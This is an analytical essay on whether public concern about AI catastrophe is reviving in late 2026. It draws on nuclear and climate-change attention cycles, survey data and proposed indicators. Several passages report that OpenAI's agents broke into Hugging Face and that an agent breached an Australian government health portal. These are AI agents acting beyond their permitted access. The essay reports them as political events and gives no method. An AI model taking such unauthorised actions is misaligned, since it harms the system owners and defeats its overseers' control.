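People learn very little from experience about the risk of an event that is unlikely in any one year. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% a year, the chance of getting through the sixteen years from the test ban to 1979 without one would have been 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%. Sixteen years without nuclear war were therefore weak evidence that the danger was small, though they probably felt like strong evidence.

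People cannot observe the risk itself, so they judge it by what they can see. Attention to nuclear weapons followed fallout, international crises, treaties and presidents' speeches much more closely than it followed the size of the arsenals. A visible but partial remedy can therefore reduce attention more than it reduces the danger. The voluntary accord of September 2026 could reduce attention to AI risk in this way if many people hear of it and think it solves the problem.

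A movement can also revive after quiet years. A sociologist who studied students in 1973 concluded that the atom bomb was "a dead issue". Nine years later, the nuclear freeze movement produced what was then the largest political demonstration in American history. Judged by polls and protests alone, concern in 1973 would have looked like marginal persistence. But people study this famous case partly because concern came back, so it doesn't show that every quiet issue returns.

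The comparison with AI has important limits. Governments own nuclear weapons, so a president who accepts the military risk can simply order a halt to testing. Private companies develop most advanced AI, and the government would generally need new laws to stop them. Millions of people also use AI systems every day and would lose something if development slowed, whereas hardly anyone outside the defence industry used nuclear weapons in their work or daily life.

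Nuclear danger was also easier to picture and measure. People had seen photographs of Hiroshima, and scientists could detect strontium-90 in milk. There has been no comparable AI catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face left no physical contamination to measure, and people needed technical reports to understand it.

Finally, the freeze was a simple proposal. The arms race was then mainly between the United States and the Soviet Union, and both would stop at the same time, which made the freeze safer for Americans to support. An AI agreement would have to cover several competing companies as well as China, and inspectors may find it harder to verify what happens inside a data centre than to detect a nuclear explosion.

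Nuclear power is more like AI than nuclear weapons are in that private companies built most of the plants and sold something people wanted. Its opponents could fight each plant through a licensing process that existed before they organised. Opponents of data centres can similarly contest local approvals. Companies don't need a federal licence to release an advanced model, so people worried about catastrophic AI risk have no equivalent venue and would first have to persuade Congress to create one.

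## Climate change as a test case

In 1972 Downs predicted that public interest in the environment would fade slowly, because pollution was visible and threatened almost everyone. There are now more than fifty years of evidence on this forecast, and it was roughly right. Donella Meadows (1995), an environmental scientist and newspaper columnist, recalled that the excitement of the first Earth Day in 1970 lasted almost a decade, helped by a series of oil crises. A backlash followed in the 1980s, and then silence. When a reporter asked her in about 1986 where all the environmentalists had gone, she replied that they had been there all along.

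Interest returned in the hot summer of 1988. By 1991 journalists were writing about a backlash again, and by April 1995, when Meadows wrote her column, they were pronouncing environmentalism dead. She predicted that the environment would be "hot again" because she had watched the media go through the same sequence twice. She was right, but she gave no date, and the next large wave of climate coverage began more than ten years later. In both 1986 and 1995, the news alone would have suggested that environmental concern had declined to marginal persistence, but it revived both times.

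Downs had allowed for such returns but did not predict this one. It is debatable whether the same issue came back. The alarm of the early 1970s was mostly about pollution, and climate change got little coverage until the 1980s, so 1988 could count as the public's discovery of a new problem. Fortunato and Penteado (2018), in *A visibilidade de desastres ecológicos no século XXI*, complain that the theory is vague about what counts as an "issue" or the "environment". Their review also shows that scholars disagree about whether the cycles occur. Howlett claimed in 2000 that empirical studies had found no sign of them, although McComas and Shanahan had recently found one in fifteen years of climate coverage in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. Following climate change alone, with one continuous count, avoids some of the ambiguity about what the issue is.

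### Newspaper coverage since 2004

The Media and Climate Change Observatory, a research group at the University of Colorado Boulder, counts news items that mention "climate change" or "global warming" in 59 countries. Its *Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming in 2025* ranks 2021 first for coverage among the 22 years from 2004 to 2025, followed by 2022, 2023, 2019, 2007, 2009, 2024, 2020, 2008 and 2025.

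The ranking shows two waves of coverage, in 2007–2009 and from 2019. Coverage in each of the nine quieter years between them was below that of 2025, the weakest year of the second wave. Even 2020, when the pandemic dominated the news, ranked above 2008. So far, the second wave has left coverage higher than the first did, as Downs would have expected. The first wave fits his claim less well. The sociologist Robert Brulle said in October 2012 that coverage had been falling back to about its 2002 level, according to Solving for Pattern's *Robert Brulle* (2013).

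Coverage may fall below this floor. In 2025 it was 14% lower than in 2024 and 38% lower than in 2021. If the 2021 level is 100, coverage was about 72 in 2024 and 62 in 2025. The Observatory's *Windfall war profits* (2026) reports that coverage in the first eight months of 2026 was another 25% below the same months of 2025. If that shortfall lasted all year, the 2026 level would be about 46. If the last four months matched those of 2025, it would be about 52. The second is more likely, because the gap had shrunk to 2% by August. Either level could be below some of the years from 2010 to 2018.

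Report Earth's *The worrying question about climate journalism right now* (2025) points out that these counts are not adjusted for the total number of articles. Because newspapers have been shrinking, the counts exaggerate the recent decline. They probably also exaggerate the first rise, since the *Guardian* had tripled in size and *The Times* had doubled by 2008. The counts may also miss British articles that discuss the "Net Zero" target without using either search term. The 2021 peak was unusually high partly because organisers had postponed a major UN conference in Glasgow from 2020. The two waves remain despite these problems, but small differences between years are unreliable.

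Politics explains the timing of the waves better than the weather does. Saunders, Grasso and Hedges (2018), in *Attention to climate change in British newspapers in three attention cycles (1997–2017)*, listed political and weather events without looking at what the press had reported. They tested whether four British newspapers published more articles with climate change in the title in the months of those events. They found that political events raised coverage more than weather did, and that left-wing papers reacted most. Newspapers also became more sensitive to events as climate coverage increased. This is the positive feedback that Baumgartner and Jones described, so the same flood or summit can get very different amounts of attention depending on when it happens.

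In *Has the latest climate change issue-attention cycle peaked?* (2022), the geographer Mike Hulme used Downs's model to make a forecast while events were still under way. He noted that Sky News had moved its daily climate programme from prime time to mid-afternoon after about a year, and that the protest movements of 2019 were losing energy. He suggested that 2021 might have been the peak and expected further waves later. He has been right about the peak so far, but attention did not collapse over the next two years, which were the next busiest on record.

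### Worry since 1989

Gallup has asked Americans how much they worry about global warming since 1989. The 2004 and 2007 figures below come from The Journalist's Resource, and the others from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

| Year | Worry "a great deal" (%) | Change from the previous low or high |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 (low) | 26 | – |
| 2007 (high) | 41 | +15 |
| 2011 (low) | 25 | −16 |
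| 2020 (high) | 46 | +21 |
| 2023 (low) | 39 | −7 |
| March 2026 | 44 | +5 |

The 2011 low was one point below the 2004 low, which is no real difference, but the 2023 low was 14 points above the 2011 low. The newspaper counts follow the same pattern, and their low point rose after the second wave but not after the first. Downs's "almost always" is therefore too strong for climate change, as it was for federal agencies.

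Worry and coverage have since diverged. In March 2026 worry was close to its record, while newspapers were publishing far fewer climate stories than a year before. The Muhlenberg College Institute of Public Opinion's *National Survey on Energy and the Environment Key Findings Report, Fall 2025* (2025) reports that a record 77% of Americans saw solid evidence of rising temperatures in 2025. A researcher relying only on newspaper counts would wrongly conclude that concern was collapsing.

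Worry also began to revive before the school strikes and Extinction Rebellion protests that helped cause the 2019 surge in coverage. Gallup's figure had already reached 45% in 2017, so the protests can't have started the rise, though they may have helped sustain it.

The floor of concern has risen only among Democrats and independents, a split the national average doesn't show. From 2009 to 2016, an average of 49% of Democrats worried a great deal, and since 2017 the average has been 69%. Over the same periods, the average rose from 29% to 45% among independents but fell from 15% to 11% among Republicans, whose figure reached a record low of 6% in 2026.

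### What moved worry between 2002 and 2010

Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, tried to explain why worry rose until 2007 and then fell. No pollster had asked the same question often enough, so they combined 74 surveys, with 14 different questions and 84,086 respondents, into a quarterly index for 2002 to 2010. The method, which James Stimson developed, estimates a common trend from changes in the answers to each repeated question, so it can combine questions that pollsters asked in different years.

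The index is roughly the percentage of Americans who saw climate change as a serious threat, according to the university press release *Political leaders play key role in how worried Americans are* (2012).

| Period | Index | Politics and the economy |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2005 | About 41 to 45 | – |
| Early 2006 to autumn 2007 | Rose to about 53 | Senior Republicans such as John McCain supported climate legislation, and unemployment was low |
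| End of 2008 | Below 45 | Republicans voted against environmental measures more often, and the financial crisis had begun |
| Spring 2009 | Brief rise | Democrats called for action as the House debated a climate bill |
| Late 2009 and 2010 | About 41 to 45 | The Senate refused to take up the issue |

Brulle and colleagues compared five possible influences: extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage, campaigning by advocacy groups, and cues from political leaders. They measured the cues by counting press statements, votes and hearings in Congress. They also allowed for unemployment, economic output, oil prices, and deaths in the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

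Cues from political leaders had the largest effect on public concern, followed by the economy. Droughts, floods, hurricanes, heat waves and ordinary scientific papers had no effect, while major reports and articles in popular science magazines had a small one. Media coverage also affected concern, but its volume depended mostly on what politicians and campaigners were saying. Brulle and Jenkins (2012), in *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change*, add that most campaigning by advocacy groups did little. The exception was *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 documentary, which increased concern strongly but briefly.

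The study makes a good case that better information alone does not produce lasting worry. Its ranking of causes is less certain, because nine years give only 36 quarterly readings for comparing many influences. From 2008 the recession and the party conflict got worse together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Some politicians may also have stopped talking about climate change because polls showed that voters had lost interest.

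The finding about weather has not held up well. A follow-up that extended the data to 2013, *Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern* (2017), lists weather among the influences on concern. Gallup found that worry rose by at least five points from the year before in 2012, 2016 and 2017, the three years when solid majorities reported an unusually warm winter. Three winters are a small sample, and there was also a presidential election in 2016 and a change of president in 2017. But a mild winter can affect much of the country at once, while most of the disasters Brulle's team counted strike one region at a time.

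### Is there a finite pool of worry?

Psychologists have suggested that people have a "finite pool of worry", so a new fear leaves less room for older ones. This is a stronger claim than saying that attention is limited.

The Covid-19 pandemic tested both ideas. Media attention to climate change clearly fell. In June 2020 the five leading American newspapers published 297 articles that mentioned climate change, their lowest monthly count of the pandemic. *Communicating Climate Change* attributes the dip to the finite "news hole", the space available for news.

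Worry is harder to judge. Gallup took its 2020 survey in March, too early to show much effect, and its 2021 figure was still at least 40%. Pew Research Center's *How views of the problems facing the nation have shifted over time* (2026) gives better evidence, because Pew asked about several problems shortly before the pandemic and again during it. These are the percentages who called each one "a very big problem":

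| Problem | September 2019 | June 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal immigration | 43 | 28 | −15 |
| Affordability of health care | 66 | 57 | −9 |
| Climate change | 48 | 40 | −8 |
| Federal budget deficit | 53 | 47 | −6 |

All four fell, as the hypothesis predicts. The deficit is the most informative case, because the government was borrowing enormous sums at the time. The share for climate change was still 40% in April 2021 but recovered to 47% by July.

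However, people who fear a problem as much as before may still rate it as smaller during a pandemic, because the words "very big" invite comparison. Later surveys also count against a fixed pool of worry. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the share of Americans who saw a very big problem rose for ten of the thirteen issues on Pew's list, including health care, the deficit and unemployment. It fell only for climate change and illegal immigration. The pandemic is therefore much better evidence for limited attention than for limited worry. This agrees with Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, in which reading about AI catastrophe did not make people less worried about present harms.

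### Parties and the thermostat

Under the thermostatic model, demand for climate policy should fall after a major law and rise after a repeal. Congress passed its first major climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, in August 2022, and President Trump's second administration has reversed many climate policies. The share of Americans calling climate change a very big problem fell from 42% in May 2022 to 36% two years later. It rose to 41% in February 2025, just after Trump returned to office.

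The pattern up to early 2025 looks thermostatic, but by November 2025 the figure was back at 36%, even though the administration had spent the year undoing climate policy. In April 2026 it was 39%. The rise in early 2025 may have had more to do with Trump's inauguration and the Los Angeles wildfires in January than with any rule that people had seen repealed.

The share of Americans who think the news underestimates global warming rose from 38% to 44% between 2025 and 2026. Gallup suggests that the policy reversals may explain both this rise and why worry remains near its high. This is possible, but news coverage of global warming fell sharply over those months, which is a simpler explanation for the rise. If that is the reason, people were responding to the drop in coverage rather than to policy.

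A proper test needs a survey question on whether government should do more. In March 2026, 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans wanted more federal climate policy, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026). Pew has asked the question for a decade, and the partisan gap has never been smaller than 51 points.

Democrats became much more worried about climate change after 2016, while Republicans became less worried even as presidents of their own party cut climate policy. A thermostatic response is possible despite a wide gap if worry in both parties rises and falls together, but here the widening gap has mostly hidden any response to policy. The party-based variant of the model fits a little better, because national worry rose under George W. Bush, fell in Barack Obama's first years, and fell again under Joe Biden. But it can't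 explain the rise in 2016, when Obama was still president.

This division did not always exist, as Carmichael and colleagues (2017) point out. In 2001, 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans blamed global warming mainly on human pollution. By 2026 the figures were 90% and 28%. Organised opponents worked to bring this about. In 2002 the Republican strategist Frank Luntz advised candidates to stress scientific uncertainty, even where there was none, and gave them a script for opposing international agreements. Guber and Bosso (2012), in *Issue Framing, Agenda Setting, and Environmental Discourse*, have little doubt that he contributed to Republican gains that year. His memo alone can't account for a change that took decades. The strategy only had to keep Republican politicians and voters together, though, which did not require a national majority.

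### High worry, low salience

In 2026, 44% of Americans worried a great deal about climate change, but only about 1% named anything to do with the environment as the country's most important problem. Climate change ranked ninth of thirteen on Pew's list.

The form of the questions explains part of the gap, but surveys of voters show that some of it is real. In November 2025, 59% of registered voters said they would prefer a candidate who supports action on global warming, according to *Climate Change in the American Mind*, from the George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication. Only 28% said they would vote solely for congressional candidates who support more renewable energy. Even that probably overstates how many would do so, because survey respondents don't have to act on their answers.

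Guber and Bosso give several reasons why worried people don't press harder. The worst effects may be decades away, while the costs of preventing them are immediate. Many people in rich countries have little direct experience of the harm. Americans also want things that conflict with climate policy, such as cheap energy and domestic oil, and they nearly always put the economy first. Gallup's figures support the point about distance, since 61% of Americans believe the effects of global warming have begun but only 45% expect a serious threat to themselves or their way of life.

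Party loyalty probably adds to this. Most people who worry a great deal about climate change already vote for Democrats, who have little to gain by competing for them. According to the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, Republican politicians also face little pressure, because congressional elections have become too uncompetitive to expose them to majority opinion.

Discouragement has also spread. In 2026, 69% of Democrats thought that the United States and other countries would not do enough about climate change, 18 points more than four years earlier. Downs expected discouraged people to lose interest. Newspaper coverage fell over those years, but Democrats remained very worried, so people can apparently stay concerned after losing hope of a solution.

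### Jumps, steps and reversals

American climate policy has moved in large jumps, but not when public concern was highest. Control of political institutions mattered more than the level of concern. Concern peaked in 2007, but no national limit on emissions followed. The House passed a climate bill in 2009, after concern had dropped, and the Senate never voted on it. The 2022 climate law passed a year after news coverage peaked, when Democrats controlled the presidency and both chambers of Congress, and no Republican voted for it.

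Friction helps explain the long wait. Britain, where a government with a majority in the House of Commons faces far fewer vetoes, passed binding emissions targets in 2008. In the United States, campaigners frustrated with Congress turned to the states, where they won smaller steps earlier, as punctuated equilibrium theory would predict.

The Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 was not enough to overcome the friction. It filled the news for months, but Guber and Bosso found that it had no demonstrable effect on national energy policy. Public debate was mostly about making BP clean up and pay. Within a year the government had allowed deepwater drilling to resume. Politicians and reporters treated the spill as one company's failure, so it did not change how the country thought about oil.

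Federal climate policy has also gone back and forth, a pattern none of the three models describes well. Obama and Biden expanded it, and Trump reversed much of what each had done. Punctuated equilibrium predicts that a new policy will usually last, because friction protects it. But a president's order has little such protection, and a law passed by one party alone is at risk once the other party wins.

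The backlash in Britain has taken the form Downs would have expected. Editorials supporting climate action in national newspapers fell from 163 in 2021 to 46 in 2025, while 98 editorials opposed it in 2025, according to Press Gazette's *Record opposition to climate action in UK national newspapers in 2025*. The opposing editorials criticised the policies, and none denied that the climate was changing. This resembles the stage of Downs's cycle at which people realise what a solution requires.

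### What a gradual risk with organised opponents has in common with AI

The main lesson for AI is that worry about climate change revived and stayed high, but mostly in one party, and the resulting policy lasted only as long as that party held power. AI had not divided Americans in this way by late 2026. In Navigator's October survey, 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation of AI, about twice the share who wanted more climate policy. But in 2001 a majority of Republicans also accepted that humans were causing global warming. Changes in the parties' concern about AI since 2023 show that a similar division could develop.

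If it does, more evidence and incidents may persuade mainly the people who already agree with campaigners on AI risk. Brulle's results suggest that bipartisan support among politicians, such as the cooperation between Hawley and Blumenthal, would help campaigners more than another report. Such support would also make any law more likely to survive the next change of president.

Fossil fuel producers had little reason to ask for limits on their own products, while several heads of AI companies asked for outside oversight in 2026. Nobody knows whether they would accept a binding law that cost them money. A small number of companies also build the most advanced AI systems, whereas greenhouse gases come from nearly every car, farm and power station. Limits on advanced AI would therefore require fewer changes in daily life than deep emissions cuts, at least at first.

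The danger from AI is harder to measure than climate change or nuclear fallout, so opponents of AI rules could dispute whether that danger is growing.

Speed is probably the most important difference between climate change and AI. The first wave of climate coverage peaked in 2007 and the second in 2021. Emissions did lasting damage in the meantime, but governments could still act when attention returned. AI systems improve noticeably within months. If they become dangerous within a few years, a revival of concern that takes as long as it did for climate change could come too late to affect how companies build them.

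## Indicators that separate a revival from marginal persistence

Nuclear fear revived after 1973 and environmental concern after 1986, though polls and headlines in those years would have suggested otherwise. Observers need measures that give different results when concern is reviving than when a minority merely keeps voicing it. They also need to choose those measures in advance, because almost any outcome looks inevitable afterwards.

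### Seven indicators

Downs's issue-attention cycle suggests measuring how quickly attention falls after a peak and the level at which it settles. The thermostatic model suggests measuring salience, and punctuated equilibrium suggests tracking new speakers, new venues and costly commitments. Brulle's climate research adds cues from political leaders.

| Indicator | Measure | If concern is reviving | If it persists at the margins | Likely false alarm |
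|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention floor | Share of news stories about AI catastrophe in months without a major incident | Settles well above the level of 2024–25 | Returns to that level | Incidents so frequent that attention has no time to fall |
| Decay after a trigger event | Weeks until half of the extra coverage has gone | Slower than after earlier events | As fast as before, or faster | A trial or inquiry that keeps one event in the news |
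| Salience | Share who name AI, unprompted, as the main problem | Rises and holds over several surveys | Stays near zero | Other problems ease, so AI moves up the list |
| Elite cues | Votes and statements by leaders of both parties | Politicians in both parties reverse earlier positions | The same few members sponsor every bill | Both parties attack AI companies for unrelated reasons |
| New speakers | Share of signatories and witnesses who were silent on the issue before | Rises | The same names recur | Celebrities who sign once and move on |
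| New venues | Bodies with authority that take up the issue | More of them make decisions | They hold hearings and decide nothing | A caucus or forum with no powers |
| Costly commitments | Laws in force, budgets, staff, penalties | Institutions give up money or freedom | Pledges, and bills that stall | A law that nobody enforces |

The table leaves out concern, because a large majority can be worried during either a revival or marginal persistence. It also leaves out demand for more regulation, because a fall in that demand could mean campaigners had won.

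A share of stories measures the attention floor better than a count does, because newspapers grow and shrink. An open question measures salience better than a rating does, because ratings can make almost any issue look important. In a Gallup survey of October 2026, climate change came last of 11 topics, yet 29% of registered voters called it extremely important to their vote, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections*. Almost nobody names the environment when Gallup asks for the country's main problem. People also rate AI as important more often than they name it in open answers.

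Commitments are informative because a politician who expects an issue to disappear can safely give a speech about it, but has no reason to spend money or lose allies over it. Introducing a bill also carries little risk. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI-related bills in 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*, and states adopted about 100 AI-related laws that year. If the two counts used similar definitions, only about one bill in twelve became law.

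Even an official order may change little. After Governor Abbott said Texas would stop issuing permits for data centres, the advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some. Nazzaro and Frazin report that Texas then shut down its automatic permit system. An indicator based only on the announcement would have dated the commitment too early.

### Why the floor says more than the peak

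Suppose attention jumps after an incident and then loses half of its excess over the floor every *h* weeks. Its level *t* weeks after the peak is

*A*ₜ = *F* + (*P* − *F*) × 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

*F* is the floor and *P* the peak. All numbers in this example are illustrative. With a floor of 20, a peak of 100 and a half-life of six weeks, the excess starts at 80. It falls to 40 after six weeks and 20 after twelve, which leaves attention at 40. Here is the same decay with a higher floor, and then with a higher peak:

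| Weeks after the peak | Floor 20, peak 100 | Floor 35, peak 100 | Floor 20, peak 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 6 | 60 | 68 | 110 |
| 12 | 40 | 51 | 65 |
| 24 | 25 | 39 | 31 |
| 52 | 20 | 35 | 20 |

When attention peaks at 100, observers can't yet tell whether it will settle at 20 or 35. The two paths differ by 11 points after twelve weeks and 15 after a year. Settling at 35 would be a lasting change if the earlier level was 20, because attention in quiet times would be three quarters higher. Doubling the peak to 200 only delays the decline by about seven weeks. A permanent rise in attention can therefore coincide with a moderate incident and be absent after the most spectacular incident of the year.

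Frequent incidents make the floor hard to measure. Suppose a new incident adds 80 points every twelve weeks. When the next one comes, a quarter of the latest jump is left, along with a sixteenth of the jump before that, and so on. These remainders add up to about 27 points, so attention would soon stop falling below 47 even though the floor was still 20. Once the incidents ended, attention would return to 20 within a year. To measure the floor in this example, a researcher would need about 24 weeks without a major incident, after which only about 7 points of the excess would remain.

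An observer can also easily mistake a higher floor for slower decay. If the floor has risen to 35 but the observer still assumes 20, a reading of 51 after twelve weeks implies a half-life of nearly nine weeks instead of six. Real attention may not have a constant half-life. If it falls quickly at first and then slowly, 24 quiet weeks will be too few.

### Combining the indicators

Bayes' rule combines several signals by multiplying the odds of a revival before seeing any of them by a likelihood ratio for each signal. This ratio is the probability of seeing the signal in a revival divided by the probability of seeing it under persistence. A signal that appears in 60% of revivals and 20% of cases of persistence has a ratio of 3. A signal with a ratio of 1 is uninformative.

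With illustrative prior odds of 1 to 3, or 25%, and ratios of 3, 2 and 1, the calculation is

1/3 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 2

The odds are now 2 to 1 in favour of a revival, a probability of 67%. This is correct only if the signals are independent, meaning that once we know whether concern is reviving, seeing one signal doesn't make another more likely. Political signals are seldom independent, since a single break-in can produce a hearing, a senator's speech and a letter with new signatories in the same month. If the signal with a ratio of 2 adds no information to the one with a ratio of 3, it should count as 1, and the odds are even. If it adds some information and counts as 1.5, the probability is 60%.

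The absence of a signal is also evidence. If a signal appears in 60% of revivals and 20% of cases of persistence, its absence has a likelihood ratio of 40 to 80, or 0.5. That would lower the odds of a revival from the starting 1:3 (25%) to 1:6 (about 14%). Someone who counts only the signals that have appeared will overestimate the chance of a revival.

The prior is the hardest number to defend because there is no reliable record of how often faded worries come back. Scholars study nuclear weapons and climate change partly because concern about them returned, and nobody has a comparable list of worries that faded for good. With more sceptical prior odds of 1 to 9, the same three signals would give only a 40% probability of a revival.

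### The reading in mid-2025

In the first week of July 2025, just after the Senate voted 99–1 against the proposed pause on state AI laws, most indicators for catastrophic risk pointed to marginal persistence. Governments had lost interest within about fifteen months of the Bletchley summit, and President Trump had revoked the main federal commitment.

Salience was negligible. *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful*, an undated online post that cites polls from 2025 and no events from 2026, put Gallup's technology category at less than 0.5%. It also reports a quick check that found AI on the opinion page of the *New York Times* only every couple of weeks. The post may have been written a few months after July, but there is little reason to think the figures were much higher then.

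Industry cues about regulation had reversed. Darrell West's *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (Brookings, 2025) reports that Sam Altman called for regulation before Congress in 2023 but told senators in May 2025 that there was no need for it.

The only signs of a revival were new speakers and new venues. The Senate vote against a ban on state AI laws had kept state legislatures open to campaigners, although California's and New York's laws on advanced models would not be signed for months. Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said after the vote that a "much broader and more diverse coalition" had formed in support of AI regulation over the previous few months. But she also said it was easy to agree "on what we don't want". People who oppose a ban on state laws may not agree on any particular law, least of all one about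 human extinction.

An observer at the time could reasonably have put the chance of a revival well below one half. But low salience and missing laws were weak evidence for that estimate, because one would also expect them a year before a revival, which puts their likelihood ratios as predictors close to 1. The floor, salience and laws tend to change late, so they are better for confirming a revival than for forecasting one. New speakers, new venues and politicians who reverse themselves can appear earlier. In July 2025 those signals slightly favoured a revival of concern about AI in general, but they were not enough to predict that OpenAI's agents would break into Hugging Face a year later.

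### The reading in December 2026

By December 2026 the two kinds of worry about AI gave different readings:

| Indicator | Catastrophe, July 2025 | Catastrophe, December 2026 | Immediate harms, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention floor | Baseline for later readings | Too early | Too early |
| Decay | Persistence | Too early | Too early |
| Salience | Persistence | Persistence | Mixed |
| Elite cues | Persistence | Revival | Revival |
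| New speakers | Mixed | Mixed | Revival |
| New venues | Weak sign of revival | Mixed | Revival |
| Costly commitments | Persistence | Mixed | Revival, mainly in towns |

The floor cannot be determined because the break-in, the Anthropic researcher's resignation, Amodei's essay, the voluntary accord and the election all came within four months. Even with no further events, the 24-week mark after election day falls in late April 2027, and the one-year minimum for calling the rise lasting falls in November 2027.

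AI had become more salient as a political subject. In an AP-NORC poll taken before the election, about four in ten registered voters wanted new laws on AI to be a high priority for the next Congress (National Herald, *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*). That put AI level with investigating the Trump administration and ahead of ending military aid to Israel, but far behind the cost of living, at about eight in ten. The poll did not specify what the laws should address, so the best evidence on the salience of catastrophe alone is still the 1% in Gallup's technology row.

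Altman, Amodei and Musk, the most prominent voices of September 2026, had all signed public warnings about AI in 2023, so their concern was less new than it seemed. Altman had also changed his public position twice in three years, if West described his 2025 testimony fairly, so his latest position is weak evidence of a lasting change. Jay Obernolte's bill and the bipartisan caucus are more informative because they brought in members of Congress who had not campaigned on the issue in 2023.

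Politicians of both parties reversed their positions on data centres under pressure. Nazzaro and Frazin report that Democrats united against the industry about a year before the election, and that Republicans such as Abbott and Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, switched later and abruptly. The Republicans' Senate campaign committee warned that data centres were an "anchor" around the neck of the party's candidate in Ohio. Abbott and Paxton both lost despite switching. Other Republicans could conclude that they should switch earlier, or that switching does not help.

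*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that political groups favouring faster AI development had plenty of money but struggled to turn it into victories. This may make members of Congress less afraid to vote for binding rules, but a race about electricity bills is weak evidence of how voters would reward a vote on testing AI models.

Most commitments on catastrophic risk still required little of those who made them. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that passing an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably also in the weeks before the new Congress. He instead sought unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, for a "kill switch" that the companies themselves would control. By early December, none of the larger bills had passed, as he had predicted. California's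 safety law was in force and New York's was due to take effect in 2027. That was more than existed in July 2025, but both laws were enacted before the surge of 2026, so the surge can't have caused them.

On immediate harms, the towns that restricted data centres made binding commitments, which may cost residents tax revenue. Saad found that more workers feared losing their jobs, but almost no institution had given anything up to protect them.

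The evidence for a revival of concern about catastrophe therefore came mainly from politicians and executives, with little support from unprompted public opinion. Most of their statements followed the same few incidents, so they should count as one or two signals rather than five or six. The case was stronger than in July 2025, but a quiet 2027 could still undo it.

### Forecasts of a backlash

West's Brookings article of 27 May 2025 drew on *Techlash*, a 2023 book by Tom Wheeler. Wheeler predicted that rapid innovation and concentrated wealth would lead the public to demand regulation, as in the early twentieth century. West expected the same for AI. Once abuses came to light, he wrote, "the political tides will turn and people will demand action".

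He got the direction right when the industry seemed to be winning. He was also right that AI divided the parties less than most issues did, at least on whether to regulate it. But the causes he named were invasions of privacy, biased algorithms, security breaches and access to government data by DOGE, Musk's cost-cutting team. He did not mention lost jobs, electricity bills or AI agents that act without permission.

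West described a "common reform cycle" in which companies promote a technology, problems accumulate, the public calls for intervention and policymakers respond. It begins much like Downs's cycle but ends with new rules rather than with the public losing interest. By December 2026, towns in Ohio had adopted new rules but Congress had not.

*Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful* came closer on the mechanism. It identified low salience as the bottleneck and predicted that public hostility would act mainly as a brake, through local and state politics. It raised the chance that an insecure politician would run as the "anti-AI candidate", but mentioned resistance to data centres in Northern Virginia only in passing. The post was advice to campaigners as much as a forecast, and it recommended talking about job loss, surveillance and decisions made by algorithms.

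Later warnings had more evidence to draw on. *A Populist Backlash Over AI is Brewing in America* (Lissner, 2026) appeared in February, nine months before the election. A photograph with the article shows a march against data centres in San Marcos, Texas, in August 2025. That march would have been a more useful early sign that summer than national polls on AI.

None of these forecasts is easy to score. West gave no date, threshold or measure, so almost any later rise in anger would have confirmed his prediction. Even a specific forecast of an AI backlash, made in 2025, could have been right or wrong depending on the measure it used. A forecast that at least 5% of Americans would name technology as the country's main problem by September 2026 would have been wrong by a wide margin. But a forecast that voters would pass at least 20 local limits on data centres in November 2026 would have been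 right, since they passed about twice that many.

People also remember the warnings that came true. Any assessment of the 2025 forecasters' foresight would have to include those who predicted a backlash for 2024 and those who expected none in 2026.

### Whether the revival reached diplomacy

Several countries build advanced AI, so a revival in one of them has limited effect unless it reaches negotiations between governments. The main test so far is the US-China dialogue. When Trump hosted Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and a communication channel for incidents. China's State Council confirmed the arrangement in nearly the same words but called the dialogue an "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The next exchange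 was due by November.

The agreement to hold the dialogue predates the revival, although the announcement came two weeks after Amodei's essay. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported that the two governments agreed to start it at a summit in Beijing in May. That was two months before the break-in at Hugging Face. Officials were then worried about Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from the public so that hackers could not exploit it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to keep such models away from "non-state actors".

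A more capable model therefore probably did more than public opinion to start the talks. Americans had become more negative about AI by the spring, but much of their concern was about jobs and data centres, which the talks are not meant to address. The summer's incidents may have influenced the content of the talks. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely reason for a notification would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.

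Progress since September has been modest. In a November speech, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that he planned to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi met there for an hour on 19 November. Xi called for coordination to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, and Trump said he wanted more cooperation on AI, according to *Доналд Тръмп* in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. It is unclear whether officials also held the separate exchange the two governments had promised for November.

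The incident channel has not yet required either government to commit much. Triolo told VOA that each would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and probably assign technical staff. The United States has no general federal requirement to report such incidents, only a non-binding request from House Democrats. A reporting law such as the FRONTIER Act is therefore the most direct way for a revival of concern in Congress to affect diplomacy. Even a working channel would leave out other countries that AI incidents can affect. According to VOA, Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal there.

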